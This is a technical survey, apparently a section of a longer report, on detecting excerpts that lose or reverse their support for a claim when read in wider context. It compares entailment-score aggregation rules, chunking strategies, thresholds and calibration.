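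If the guess is right, the verdicts on the excerpt and the window will match. If the excerpt is about somebody else, a window that includes the right name may change the verdict from entailment to neutral. That flip would be useful, because the excerpt was never evidence for the claim. With a model of this kind, most incomplete excerpts should therefore cause no flip, and the ones that do should often be the harmful ones. The hybrid version of MultiVerS instead usually withheld a verdict when the excerpt was incomplete. The share of excerpts whose verdicts flip thus depends partly on the model's training, and a rate measured with one model may not hold for another.

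Chen and colleagues weakened this tendency by removing training pairs in which the premise and an entailed or contradicted claim shared few words. The share of neutral pairs that the model correctly labelled as neutral rose from 54% to 69%.

### Excerpts that mislead

Few of the dependent excerpts above would seriously mislead a reader, since the missing text usually confirms the obvious reading. Most of what is known about excerpts that do mislead comes from research on other kinds of text.

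Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, analysed 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated, from politicians, social-media users and others. Yi counts a message as misleading if it encourages a conclusion that the evidence does not warrant, even if every statement in it is true. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them. Of the 2,052 messages with an identified mechanism, 17.6% misled mainly by omitting or selecting information, and another 11.2% by putting authentic material in the wrong context. Together, these outnumber the 16.1% that relied on invented or altered content.

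This shows that lost context is an important way of misleading people, but not that it is common. Fact-checkers choose messages that look doubtful, and only 63 of the 2,216 turned out not to be misleading, so the sample cannot show what share of ordinary messages, let alone excerpts, would mislead a reader.

The missing information may also lie outside the source. In one of Yi's examples, a post compared accurate poverty figures under two American presidents without giving due weight to the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that affected those figures. If the figures came from a statistical table, a wider window of the source might mention neither.

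Yi then gave five language models each message with a short description of its setting, but without the fact-checkers' evidence. The models could usually state what a reader would conclude, and 84–97% of their answers fully matched the reference. They were much worse at identifying how the message misled, and the best model's average F1 across the categories was 0.520. An omission is hard to detect from the message alone, which is a good argument for giving a model more of the source instead of asking it whether an excerpt looks misleading. Yi also describes a dataset called MM-Misleading, whose design is much closer to the check because it compares the impression left by a news preview with what the full article supports.

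A true statement can also mislead when it is about the wrong year, place or person. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured how strongly such statements affect language models. They paired each of 959 multiple-choice questions with a true statement that did not apply to it, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about the 2015 wage. They tested six models on questions that each model could answer correctly unaided. The inapplicable statement made the models switch to the wrong answer it suggested in 29.3% of cases, while a false statement about the right year, place or person did so in 75.4%. Excluding one model that was unusually easy to mislead lowers the 29.3% to 20.6%.

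The rate seemed to depend heavily on the type of mismatch. It was 7.6% for one set of questions about places and 73.6% for questions about different things that share a name. The questions came from different sources, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But the high rate for shared names fits the finding that entailment models readily treat two subjects as one.

Every question included an inapplicable statement by design, so these rates measure only how often such a statement does damage once it has reached the model. They may also be too low for real excerpts, because each statement in the experiment named its own year, place or subject, and a real excerpt may have lost that detail.

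When Wang and colleagues added a statement that gave the correct answer, the 29.3% fell to 0.9%. Widening a window will often help less, because the surrounding text may show that a figure is from 2016 without giving the figure for 2015. The model then has to detect that the excerpt doesn't apply. When asked directly, the models identified only 62.4% of such mismatches. Even on questions where they identified the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only the inapplicable statement. A window that includes the missing date may therefore still produce a mistaken verdict.

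### The missing rates

These studies suggest that excerpts often need context, but that context reverses their meaning much less often. None measures the share of excerpts in real question-answering output that would stop supporting a claim when read in a wider window, which is the rate that matters most for the check.

Of the studies described earlier, the one by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to showing how often an excerpt depends on its surroundings, because they found misleading quotes in real answers, though only a few. The other studies are less direct. Metropolitansky and Larson added missing context to the claims rather than to the evidence, and the people who chose misleading quotes in Ought's experiment were trying to defend false claims.

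An annotator looking for fair evidence, a program ranking sentences by similarity to a claim, and a person trying to win an argument will choose different excerpts from the same page. Nobody seems to have compared how often wider text reverses the verdicts on their excerpts. There are also no good figures for how far the correcting text usually lies from the excerpt, so it is unclear how many reversals *W*₁ would catch and how many would need a whole section.

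Some of the material for such a study already exists. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues built *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), a collection of questions with conflicting answers, by taking evidence sentences from two fact-checking datasets and restoring the full passages around them, which averaged 252 words. They point out that an answer drawn from one sentence should be checked against the whole passage. They also describe conflicting information as infrequent in arbitrary sources, another hint that reversals are uncommon.

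To measure how often excerpts lose their support in context, researchers could collect excerpts and claims from a working system, then have one group of readers judge each claim from the excerpt alone and another judge it from a wide window. If 20 of 1,000 excerpts lost their support, the estimate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But readers who disagreed as often as the workers on AmbiFC would produce more than 20 changes by chance. A third group would therefore need to judge the excerpts alone again, to show how often verdicts differ between groups reading the same text.

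## Whether combining chunk scores keeps or hides a reversal

A window can contain the sentence that corrects an excerpt and still get the wrong verdict because of how the software passes the window to the model. Each of the nested windows described earlier goes to the model as a single premise, so the model processes the excerpt and its surroundings together. Many fact-checking systems instead cut a long text into *chunks*, from a sentence to several hundred tokens long, and run the model on each chunk separately. They then use a rule to combine the chunk scores into one score (*aggregation*).

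Chunks keep every premise short and within the model's input limit. But researchers designed the usual rules for combining chunk scores to find support for a claim, and a misleading excerpt already seems to provide it. If the correcting sentence is in a different chunk from the excerpt, most of these rules either ignore it or treat it like any irrelevant sentence.

### SummaC's table of scores

Laban and colleagues developed a simple version of this method for checking news summaries. Their system, SummaC, runs an entailment model on every pairing of a source sentence (the premise) with a summary sentence (the claim). The entailment probabilities form a *pair matrix*. Their example has four source sentences and three summary sentences:

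| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no training of its own, takes the highest score in each column and averages the results:

(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

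The third summary sentence lowers the average because nothing in the source supports it. Without that sentence, the score would be 0.985.

The researchers also tried the minimum and the mean at each step. Balanced accuracy on their six datasets was:

| Rule across source sentences | Minimum across summary sentences | Mean across summary sentences | Maximum across summary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
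| Minimum | 53.1% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Mean | 60.5% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 72.1% | 69.1% |

The rule for combining scores across source sentences matters far more than the rule for combining them across summary sentences. Replacing the maximum with the minimum across source sentences lowers performance by 11.7 to 16.4 points, while changing the rule across summary sentences shifts it by at most 4.3. This makes sense for summaries, because one source sentence is often enough to support a summary sentence, and most of the others are about something else.

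The check for lost context tests a single claim, so its matrix has one column and only the rule for combining scores across source sentences matters. The maximum seems to be the best rule in the table, but that result may not carry over to this check. The errors that Laban and colleagues describe are mostly ones that a summariser introduced, such as a reversed meaning, a swapped name or an invented detail. A rule can be good at finding those and useless for finding a summary that copies a true sentence but omits its correction.

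### A learned rule

The maximum depends on one score per column, so a single wrong score can determine the result. To reduce this risk, Laban and colleagues built a second version of SummaC that uses every score in the column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 bins, each 0.02 wide. With only five bins, the first column of the matrix above would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8.

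A convolution layer then turns the counts into a score. Its kernel, the set of weights it learns, has one weight for each bin, so the calculation is just a weighted sum. With *n*_b for the count in bin *b* and *w*_b for the weight, and leaving out any constant,

score = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*n*₅₀

The researchers learned the weights from 10,000 summaries, some of which a program had altered to make them inconsistent with their sources. The learned rule reached 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the zero-shot rule. It was 8.0 points better on one dataset but 5.7 points worse on another. It also did worse than the zero-shot rule when the underlying entailment model was trained only on SNLI's image captions.

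These results are from 2021, and newer checkers do better. Most of those described below use longer chunks, but several still take the maximum chunk score across the source.

### What each rule does as the window grows

Suppose that every sentence is its own chunk. Widening the window then adds new scores without changing the old ones. If the window has *n* sentences with entailment scores *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and the next sentence has score *x*, then

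max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, *x*) ≥ max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, *x*) ≤ min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

The maximum chunk score can't fall as the window widens, so it can't show that the wider text took support away. If the excerpt alone is scored as entailing the claim, every wider window will be too.

Taking the minimum of the chunk scores means that widening the window can never raise the combined score, and one neutral sentence is enough to bring it close to zero. Almost any window contains a sentence that does not entail the claim by itself, so nearly every excerpt, misleading or not, would lose its support.

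The mean moves towards each new score. If it is *m* before the new sentence, it changes by

(*x* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

A neutral sentence, with a score near zero, lowers the mean. For a one-sentence excerpt with score *e* and neutral neighbours, the mean for window *W*ₖ is roughly *e*/(2*k* + 1). Even an excerpt with a score of 1 would average about 0.33 at *W*₁ and 0.20 at *W*₂. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict on every such excerpt would flip at *W*₁.

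The drug report shows all three problems. Sentence 2 is the excerpt, and sentence 3 is the correction ("Once age was taken into account, the difference disappeared"). Suppose that, read separately, the four sentences have entailment scores of 0.02, 0.92, 0.03 and 0.01 for the claim that the drug shortens hospital stays. (The numbers are invented.) The combined scores are then:

| Sentences scored | Maximum | Minimum | Mean |
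|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the excerpt) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1, 2 and 3 (*W*₁) | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 (*W*₂) | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 and 4 (no correction) | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The maximum stays at 0.92 throughout. The minimum is close to zero for any group of more than one sentence, including the last row, where the correction is missing and the excerpt would be fair. The mean is 0.32 both for sentences 1 to 3, which include the correction, and for the last row, which doesn't.

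When chunk scores are combined by taking the minimum or the mean, the verdict flips for nearly all misleading excerpts and nearly all fair ones. The earlier ratio *R* is therefore close to 1, and a flip gives almost no information about whether an excerpt is misleading. Taking the maximum never produces this kind of flip.

Histograms are harder to predict because the effect of a new sentence depends on the learned weights. In the drug report, the scores of sentences 1 and 3 (0.02 and 0.03) both fall in the second of the 50 bins. Sentence 4 falls in the first, and sentence 2 in the 47th. The combined scores are:

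*W*₀: *w*₄₇

*W*₁: *w*₄₇ + 2*w*₂

*W*₂: *w*₄₇ + 2*w*₂ + *w*₁

So sentence 1, a mild warning, has the same effect on the score as sentence 3, the correction. Each further neutral sentence in the lowest bin changes the score by *w*₁. As the window grows to include more of these sentences, the score falls if *w*₁ is negative and rises if it is positive, whatever the sentences are about.

Dividing the counts by the number of sentences would stop this steady drift. Adding a neutral sentence in the lowest bin to a window of *n* sentences with score *s* would then change the score by (*w*₁ − *s*)/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the window grows. But the rule would behave like the mean, and the score would change most in the narrowest windows, where stability matters most for the check.

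If the excerpt is one sentence, the check would also start from an input unlike those the learned rule was trained on, because a single score gives a histogram with only one nonzero count. Laban and colleagues did not test the rule with whole articles as single premises, because these give the same kind of histogram.

A histogram also doesn't record order. The counts are the same whether sentence 3 comes right after the excerpt or on another page, although on another page "the difference" would probably refer to something else.

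### Why a better rule would not help

All these rules fail for the same reason. Let *f*(*s*) be the three probabilities that the model gives for sentence *s* and the claim, and let *g* be any rule for combining them:

score = *g*(*f*(*s*₁), *f*(*s*₂), …, *f*(*s*ₙ))

Sentence 3 probably looks neutral on its own, much like "The patients were all adults". If the model gives those two sentences the same probabilities, swapping one for the other doesn't change the combined score, whatever *g* is. A more complicated rule, or one trained on more data, has the same limitation.

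In practice the probabilities will differ slightly, and a learned rule might make use of that. But the model's input does not include what "the difference" refers to, so its scores can reflect only general clues, such as words that often appear in corrections. Separate scoring discards the relation between sentences 2 and 3, which is the information that matters, before the rule is applied.

Separate scoring also handles incomplete excerpts badly. If an excerpt says only that "he" ran the company, the model can use the name in the previous sentence only if it reads both sentences together. The maximum score can still rise if another sentence supports the claim by itself, but that is only weak evidence that the excerpt was incomplete.

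### Looking for contradictions

A rule could also flag an excerpt when any sentence in the wider window strongly contradicts the claim. The highest contradiction score can rise as the window grows, so unlike maximum entailment, it can at least indicate that the added text counts against the claim.

This works when the correcting sentence contradicts the claim by itself. If the report said "The drug did not shorten hospital stays once age was taken into account", a model should give that sentence a high contradiction score. Distant corrections are more likely to contradict the claim by themselves than nearby ones, which can refer to earlier text with phrases such as "the difference" and so seem neutral when scored alone.

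The rule also misses undercutting text, such as the sentence about the builder's brochure, which removes support for the claim without contradicting it.

False alarms also become more likely. The highest contradiction score can't fall as the window grows, so adding more sentences can't undo a mistake on an irrelevant one. Entailment models seem prone to this mistake, since Chen and colleagues found that these models often label sentences about different subjects as contradictory.

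Laban and colleagues tested whether contradiction scores improved their learned rule. With their best entailment model, the rule reached 74.4% using only entailment scores, 72.5% using only contradiction scores, and 74.0% using both. With two other models, adding contradiction scores to entailment scores helped by a point or less. So contradiction scores were almost as informative as entailment scores about errors in summaries, but combining the two gave little or no improvement over entailment scores alone.

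Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, split a summary into single facts. For each fact, they score every source sentence by its entailment probability minus its contradiction probability and keep the highest score. They intend the subtraction to penalise claims that conflict with anything in the source, but taking the maximum largely defeats this purpose. Suppose one sentence has probabilities of 0.92 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction, and another has 0.01 and 0.95. Their scores are 0.90 and −0.94, so the rule keeps 0.90 and the conflict has no effect.

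FENICE scores longer passages only for facts whose best sentence scores below 0.8. Like DeepSciVerify, it would therefore usually not check the wider text when an excerpt already appears to support the claim.

### Putting the strongest sentences together

Schuster and colleagues, whose model is called SeNtLI, developed two ways to combine sentence scores. The difference between the two shows the value of reading sentences together.

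In the simpler method, *retrieve-and-predict*, the model scores each sentence of the source separately. The method then finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score:

*E* = max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

*C* = max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)

If neither *E* nor *C* is above 0.5, the verdict is neutral. Otherwise, it is entailment if *E* is larger and contradiction if *C* is larger. Neither score can fall as the window grows, so a verdict of entailment can become contradiction but never neutral. In the drug report, the correct verdict changes from entailment to neutral, so this method cannot detect the problem.

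The second method, *retrieve-and-rerank*, uses the scores only to choose sentences. It takes the *K* sentences that most strongly entail the claim and the *K* that most strongly contradict it, and joins them into one premise so that the model can compare the two sides. It then runs the model twice more, once with the entailing sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and averages the results.

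The researchers tested both methods on ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts that averages 80 sentences per document, with short claims about what each contract requires or allows. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Contradiction | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-and-predict | 0.257 | 0.573 |
| Retrieve-and-rerank, *K* = 1 | 0.363 | 0.659 |
| Retrieve-and-rerank, *K* = 5 | 0.404 | 0.652 |

These results are zero-shot, since the model had no training on contracts. Reading the chosen sentences together improved results for both labels, contradiction more than entailment. Adding more sentences on each side improved results for contradiction further but not for entailment.

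The benefit of reranking almost vanished after the researchers trained the model on contracts. Its contradiction score was 0.521 with retrieve-and-predict, 0.537 with *K* = 1 and 0.520 with *K* = 5, while its entailment score fell slightly with reranking. Perhaps the trained model judged single clauses more reliably, which left fewer errors for the second reading to correct. Reranking also did not improve results on long news texts, where the task had only two labels. It is therefore useful for a model working on unfamiliar text, but it is not a general remedy.

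For the check, reranking is better than any rule that only combines scores, because it can put sentences 2 and 3 in the same premise. Sentence 2 would be chosen as the most entailing, and sentence 3 would be chosen if it had the highest contradiction score, however low that score was. A score of 0.05 might well be enough in a window of four sentences, but in a contract or a research paper some other sentence would almost certainly score higher.

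The order of the sentences can also change their meaning. With the contradicting sentence first, the model would read:

"Once age was taken into account, the difference disappeared. Patients given the drug left hospital two days earlier."

In this order, the second sentence sounds like a result that survived the adjustment. Averaging the results from the two orders would give this misreading half the weight. A version for the check should put the chosen sentences back in their original order, which takes no extra effort.

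### Longer chunks

Longer chunks make it more likely that an excerpt and its correction stay together. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes AlignScore, a 2023 checker often used in comparisons, which cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and scores each sentence of the claim against every chunk. It then keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages them. SummaC's zero-shot method combines scores the same way, but AlignScore uses longer premises and a model trained on far more kinds of data.

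LIM-RA combines scores in the same way as AlignScore but learned from cleaned data, and about a tenth as much of it. On five of SummaC's six datasets, scored on the same 50-to-100 scale as InFusE, the learned version of SummaC got 80.5, AlignScore 82.9 and LIM-RA 87.6. The gain from AlignScore to LIM-RA came mainly from better training data and a different base model, since the rule for combining scores stayed the same.

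A single chunk score can still be badly wrong. In one example, a source gives the height of mountains as "about 2,000 ft". AlignScore gave a matching claim 0.98, but the score fell to 0.02 when the claim used "2000 ft", without the comma. The check avoids this problem by keeping the claim's wording fixed, but a source might write the same number differently in different places.

*Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called SCALE. It cuts the source into chunks of 512 tokens and prompts a language model to answer yes or no to whether each chunk implies the claim. It turns the model's scores for the two answers into a probability and keeps the highest probability across the chunks. Because SCALE has no separate score for contradiction, it can't distinguish a chunk that opposes the claim from one that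 is unrelated to it.

The researchers tested SCALE on summaries of television scripts that averaged about 6,000 tokens. One version of SCALE scored 76.1 on the same measure, which runs from 50 for guessing to 100. The learned version of SummaC scored 50.9, and SeNtLI scored 42.2. Part of the gap may come from the different underlying models. But when the researchers varied only SCALE's chunk size, its performance rose sharply as chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens. Its probabilities were also closer to the true rate of correct answers with chunks of 500 to 1,000 tokens than with chunks below 400.

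Dialogue is hard to score one sentence at a time, because a line such as "I told her yesterday" means little alone. Annotators marked an average of five relevant lines per summary sentence. Long chunks may have less of an advantage on an encyclopedia article, where more sentences make sense on their own.

Long chunks avoid the problem when the window is narrow enough to fit in one. At 30 tokens per sentence, *W*₅ has about 330 tokens and fits in one AlignScore chunk, and *W*₈ has about 510 and just fits in one SCALE chunk. If the software splits only the window, the model scores it in a single pass, with no chunk scores to combine.

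If the software cuts up the whole document first, a boundary may fall between the excerpt and its correction. Suppose each chunk has *m* sentences, chunks don't overlap, and the excerpt is equally likely to be anywhere in its chunk. If the correction comes *d* sentences later, and *d* is no more than *m*, the chance that they are in different chunks is

*d* / *m*

A chunk of 350 tokens has about 12 sentences and one of 512 tokens has about 17, which gives:

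| Chunk length | Correction in the next sentence | Correction five sentences later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 100% | 100% |
| 2 sentences | 50% | 100% |
| 12 sentences | 8% | 42% |
| 17 sentences | 6% | 29% |

With the maximum, every such separation is likely to hide the reversal, because the chunk with the excerpt still entails the claim.

Overlapping chunks make a reversal easier to miss when the combined score is the maximum of the chunk scores. Some chunk will contain both the excerpt and its correction, but the excerpt will also appear in other chunks, and one of them may end just before the correction. That chunk gets a high score, which becomes the combined score. FENICE has this flaw when it uses longer passages, because it scores every run of five consecutive sentences and keeps the highest score. In a longer drug report, one of those runs would end with sentence 2.

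Repetition causes the same problem even without overlap. If a paper's abstract gives the two-day difference and its results section gives both the difference and the adjustment, the maximum score will be the abstract's.

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, object to fixed chunks for a related reason. They argue that cutting a long document every few hundred tokens breaks up its sections and paragraphs, so a checker may lose context it needs. Their system, StructScore, uses a parser that links parts of a text by relations such as contrast, condition and elaboration. It cuts the document at the boundaries of the larger units the parser finds. When the parser fails, it groups sentences by paragraph.

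Splitting the text along these units might help the check, because sentence 3 contrasts with sentence 2 and the parser could keep them together. It would not help with a limitations section many pages later, which any sensible analysis would put in a different unit.

### Support that needs two passages

The same weakness can hide support as well as reversals. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use a made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage states that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. No passage supports the claim by itself, so the maximum score across passages should be low, but a model that reads all three together should find that they entail the claim.

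Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that scoring sentences separately does not directly handle claims like this. They report that they did not see this limitation in their applications, because most sentences were sufficiently self-contained. That may be true of contracts and encyclopedia introductions, but in the scientific abstracts Wadden and colleagues examined, about a third of the evidence depended on the rest of the abstract. Laban and colleagues raise a similar concern about summaries that merge two source sentences into one.

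The fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied avoids the problem at first, because a language model reads up to eight passages together and gives one verdict on the claim. The model also labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence level. A separate program then accepts a verdict of "supported" only if at least one passage is labeled as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

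This safeguard again relies on the maximum passage score, because it requires the strongest single passage to pass a threshold even though the model read all the passages together to reach its verdict. In two of the cases that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, two passages jointly supported a claim and the model reached the correct verdict. But it had marked each passage as only partial support, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

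The two cases show that reading passages together is not enough if a later step judges them one by one. A check for lost context could make the same mistake if it read the whole window in one pass but reported a flip only when a single sentence contradicted the claim. Two cases can't show how common the problem is, and the researchers describe their classification of the errors as exploratory.

### Keeping the excerpt in every chunk

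A source that is too long for one pass has to be split into chunks. As before, each premise can include the excerpt along with other text, here a different part of the source for each chunk. The minimum, which was useless for separate sentences, is then the natural way to combine the scores. Every premise contains the evidence for the claim, so a low score suggests that the added text weakened that evidence.

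In the invented numbers from the earlier growing-premise example, adding sentence 4 to the excerpt gave a score of 0.83 and adding sentence 3 gave 0.22. The minimum is 0.22, which identifies sentence 3 as the source of the low score. Without sentence 3, the minimum would be 0.83, so a fair excerpt would keep its support.

The maximum would still be wrong here because the premise with sentence 4 keeps it at 0.83. The mean would be better than before, but it would show the reversal less clearly as the document grew. If one premise out of 20 scored 0.22 and the rest scored 0.83, the mean would be about 0.80, which would almost hide the reversal.

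Adding sentences in blocks takes less compute than adding them one at a time, and it keeps neighbouring sentences together. The excerpt and the block should stay in their original order. A mark should show where text is missing, because otherwise a phrase like "the difference" in a distant passage may wrongly seem to refer to the excerpt. An entailment model that wasn't trained on such marks may process them incorrectly, so this needs testing.

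A search by halves could further reduce the number of model runs. To show users which text supports a claim, Lattimer and colleagues split the source in two, keep the half with the higher score, and repeat until one line remains. In 47% of cases, this found a line that annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 34% for SeNtLI. For a misleading excerpt, the search would probably end at the excerpt, which the user already has. The check could instead add each half of the other sentences to the excerpt and keep the half that lowers the score more. With 64 other sentences, this would take 12 runs instead of 64, though the first few premises would be long and could distract the model.

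One bad score is still enough to cause a false alarm, so for most excerpts a single pass over a modest window is simpler and safer. Adding the excerpt to separate blocks is worth the extra runs mainly when the source is too long for one pass, or when the correction may be far from the excerpt.

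## Where to set the threshold and how to rule out distraction

Even when a model reads an excerpt and its correction together, someone has to decide how large a change in the scores counts as a warning. A high threshold misses misleading excerpts, and a low one flags fair excerpts whose scores changed for no good reason.

### Two scores, two chances of error

A verdict flip depends on two scores, so an error in either can cause one. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, with independent errors on the excerpt and the window. For a fair excerpt, the verdict flips when exactly one of the two is wrong:

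2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

The flip is therefore wrong almost twice as often as a single verdict. For excerpts that do support the claim, counting a flip only when the verdict changes from support to non-support halves this error rate.

Soft flips have a similar problem, but shared errors can offset it. If the error in each score has standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, then the error in the fall *D*ₖ has standard deviation

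σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in the excerpt and window scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the fall in score from excerpt to window has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so it is noisier than either score. If the correlation ρ between the errors is above 0.5, the fall is less noisy than a single score. Odd wording in the claim affects both scores and raises ρ, while distraction affects only the window score and lowers ρ.

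A tiny change can flip a verdict that is close to a cut-off, and the number of verdicts that close depends on the model. Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, built a system that compares scientific claims with the papers cited for them. Its four labels include "supported" and "topical match", which means the paper is on the right topic but lacks the evidence. To correct a bias, they multiplied the probability of "supported" by 1.4 and that of "topical match" by 0.65, and reduced the probability of a third label by less. This changed only 33 of one model's 2,162 verdicts, 21 from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong.

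That is 1.5% of verdicts, and misleading excerpts may be almost as rare. Li and colleagues had trained their entailment model on this task, so a model applied to unfamiliar text might produce more borderline verdicts. No adjustment of this kind fixes a confident mistake. For example, one claim credited a paper's system with a mechanism from a different system, in words that closely matched the paper, and the model still labeled it supported with high confidence.

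### Three rules for a flip

The rule for a flip can require a change of label, a minimum fall in the score, or a high score on the excerpt together with a low one on the window. With invented scores and cut-offs, the three rules give different results:

| Entailment, excerpt | Entailment, window | Crosses 0.5 | Falls by at least 0.3 | At least 0.8, then at most 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.47 | Flip | No flip | No flip |
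| 0.98 | 0.60 | No flip | Flip | No flip |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Flip | Flip | No flip |
| 0.86 | 0.21 | Flip | Flip | Flip |

The first two rows show the weakness of hard flips described earlier. Requiring a minimum fall avoids it, but would also flag a fall from 0.45 to 0.07, even though the excerpt was never good evidence.

With two cut-offs, an excerpt is flagged only if it scores at least *H* alone and its wider window scores at most *L*. The score of every flagged excerpt has therefore fallen by at least *H* − *L*, here 0.4. This rule misses partial losses of support, such as the one in the second row. It also never tests an excerpt that scores 0.7 alone, though a reviewer might want to look at such weak evidence anyway. Two cut-offs seem the best choice for a first screening because they tolerate the most noise in the scores. The right values depend on the model and the text.

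### How published systems choose their cut-offs

Laban and colleagues chose a threshold for each of their six datasets using validation examples separate from the test examples. They could do this because every dataset came with labels, which a new collection of excerpts would not have.

Schuster and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 when they had no examples to tune on. They warn that their model's scores are not calibrated and should not be read as probabilities, especially on text unlike the training data. On DocNLI, a collection of long documents mostly from the news, the model reached an F1 score of 0.345 with this cut-off. Tuning the cut-off on 0.2% of the development set (examples reserved for such choices) raised the score to 0.408. Tuning doesn't always matter this much, since simple thresholds were competitive on Laban and colleagues' datasets in early trials.

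The same cut-off can mean different things in different systems. Pavlíček and colleagues apply their cut-off of 0.6 to a confidence level that a language model writes for each passage. *R2VC* (2026) describes a fact-checker that can change a verdict to "Uncertain" when the estimated probability that the verdict is correct is below 0.60. A separate, simpler model computes this probability, after learning from 10,000 held-out examples how often verdicts with similar features were right.

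### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between the scores and the rate of correct verdicts.

A language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a calibrated score. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested this on scientific questions.

 

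Several models estimated how likely their answers were to be correct. Their estimates averaged 0.87, but only 83% of the answers were correct, and the calibration error was 0.139. An external checker scored the same answers by the share of their checkable claims that passed, and its scores had an error of 0.093.

Platt scaling improved the checker further. This method uses labelled examples to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, that turn a raw score *s* into a probability:

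*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*)))

On a held-out half of the data, it cut the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.060. For the check, fitting *a* and *b* separately for excerpts and for each window length would be safer, because a raw score of 0.7 may mean different things for a sentence and a paragraph. That requires labelled windows as well as labelled excerpts.

Calibration can also change which excerpts look most suspicious. On the raw scores, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is slightly larger than a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 (0.10 against 0.08). A typical correction for an overconfident model halves the log-odds. The fall from 0.55 to 0.45 then becomes about 0.525 to 0.475, while the fall from 0.98 to 0.90 becomes 0.875 to 0.75, which is more than twice as large.

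*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification* gives another reason for caution.

 

That 2025 paper, on fact-checking answers that a language model bases on retrieved documents, reports that calibrating AlignScore may make the final scores worse at ranking claims, possibly because calibration blurs fine differences between them. Raw scores may therefore work better if the aim is only to rank excerpts for review. Calibration matters more when using a fixed cut-off.

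### Contradiction as the stronger signal

A rise in contradiction may deserve a lower threshold than a fall in entailment. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) used an NLI model to compare machine-written text with its sources on nine of TRUE's datasets. About 2,700 faithful texts had entailment scores near zero, so a low score was weak evidence of a problem. The model rated almost all of those texts neutral. When it rated a text contradictory, the text was nearly always unfaithful.

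Subtracting the contradiction score from the entailment score, as the margin *M*ₖ does, raised performance by 1.9 points on average, on the 50-to-100 scale used earlier for InFusE. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, which improved by 9.1 and 6.5 points. Replies in a conversation often include harmless remarks that no source could entail, such as "I love american pancakes". On summaries, the change ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points, which fits Laban and colleagues' finding that contradiction scores added little there.

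A user could, for example, flag any window with a contradiction score above 0.5, but flag a change to neutral only if the entailment score is very low. This would work only if the window stays on the claim's subject, since Chen and colleagues found that most contradiction verdicts on sentences from the wrong article were incorrect.

### Why rare problems need a low false-alarm rate

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 1,000 excerpts mislead. If the check catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the fair ones, it gives 24 correct warnings and 97 false ones, so about 20% of its warnings are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% would cut the false warnings to about 19 and raise the share of correct warnings to 55%. Catching every misleading excerpt, with the false-alarm rate still at 10%, would raise that share to only 24%.

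The ratio *R* from earlier, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, gives the general rule:

correct warnings / false warnings = (misleading excerpts / fair excerpts) × *R*

With 30 misleading excerpts and 970 fair ones, *R* has to exceed 32 before most warnings are correct.

The check would be much more useful if misleading excerpts were more common. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of academic journals. In one, nearly 20% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals misrepresented their sources, and in the other, 25% of 250 citations in prominent science journals did. If 20% of excerpts were misleading, the check with 80% detection and 10% false alarms would be right in two-thirds of its warnings. But the journal figures cover every kind of mismatch between a citation and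 its source, including bad paraphrases and minor inaccuracies, so the rate for word-for-word excerpts that mislead because they lack context is probably much lower.

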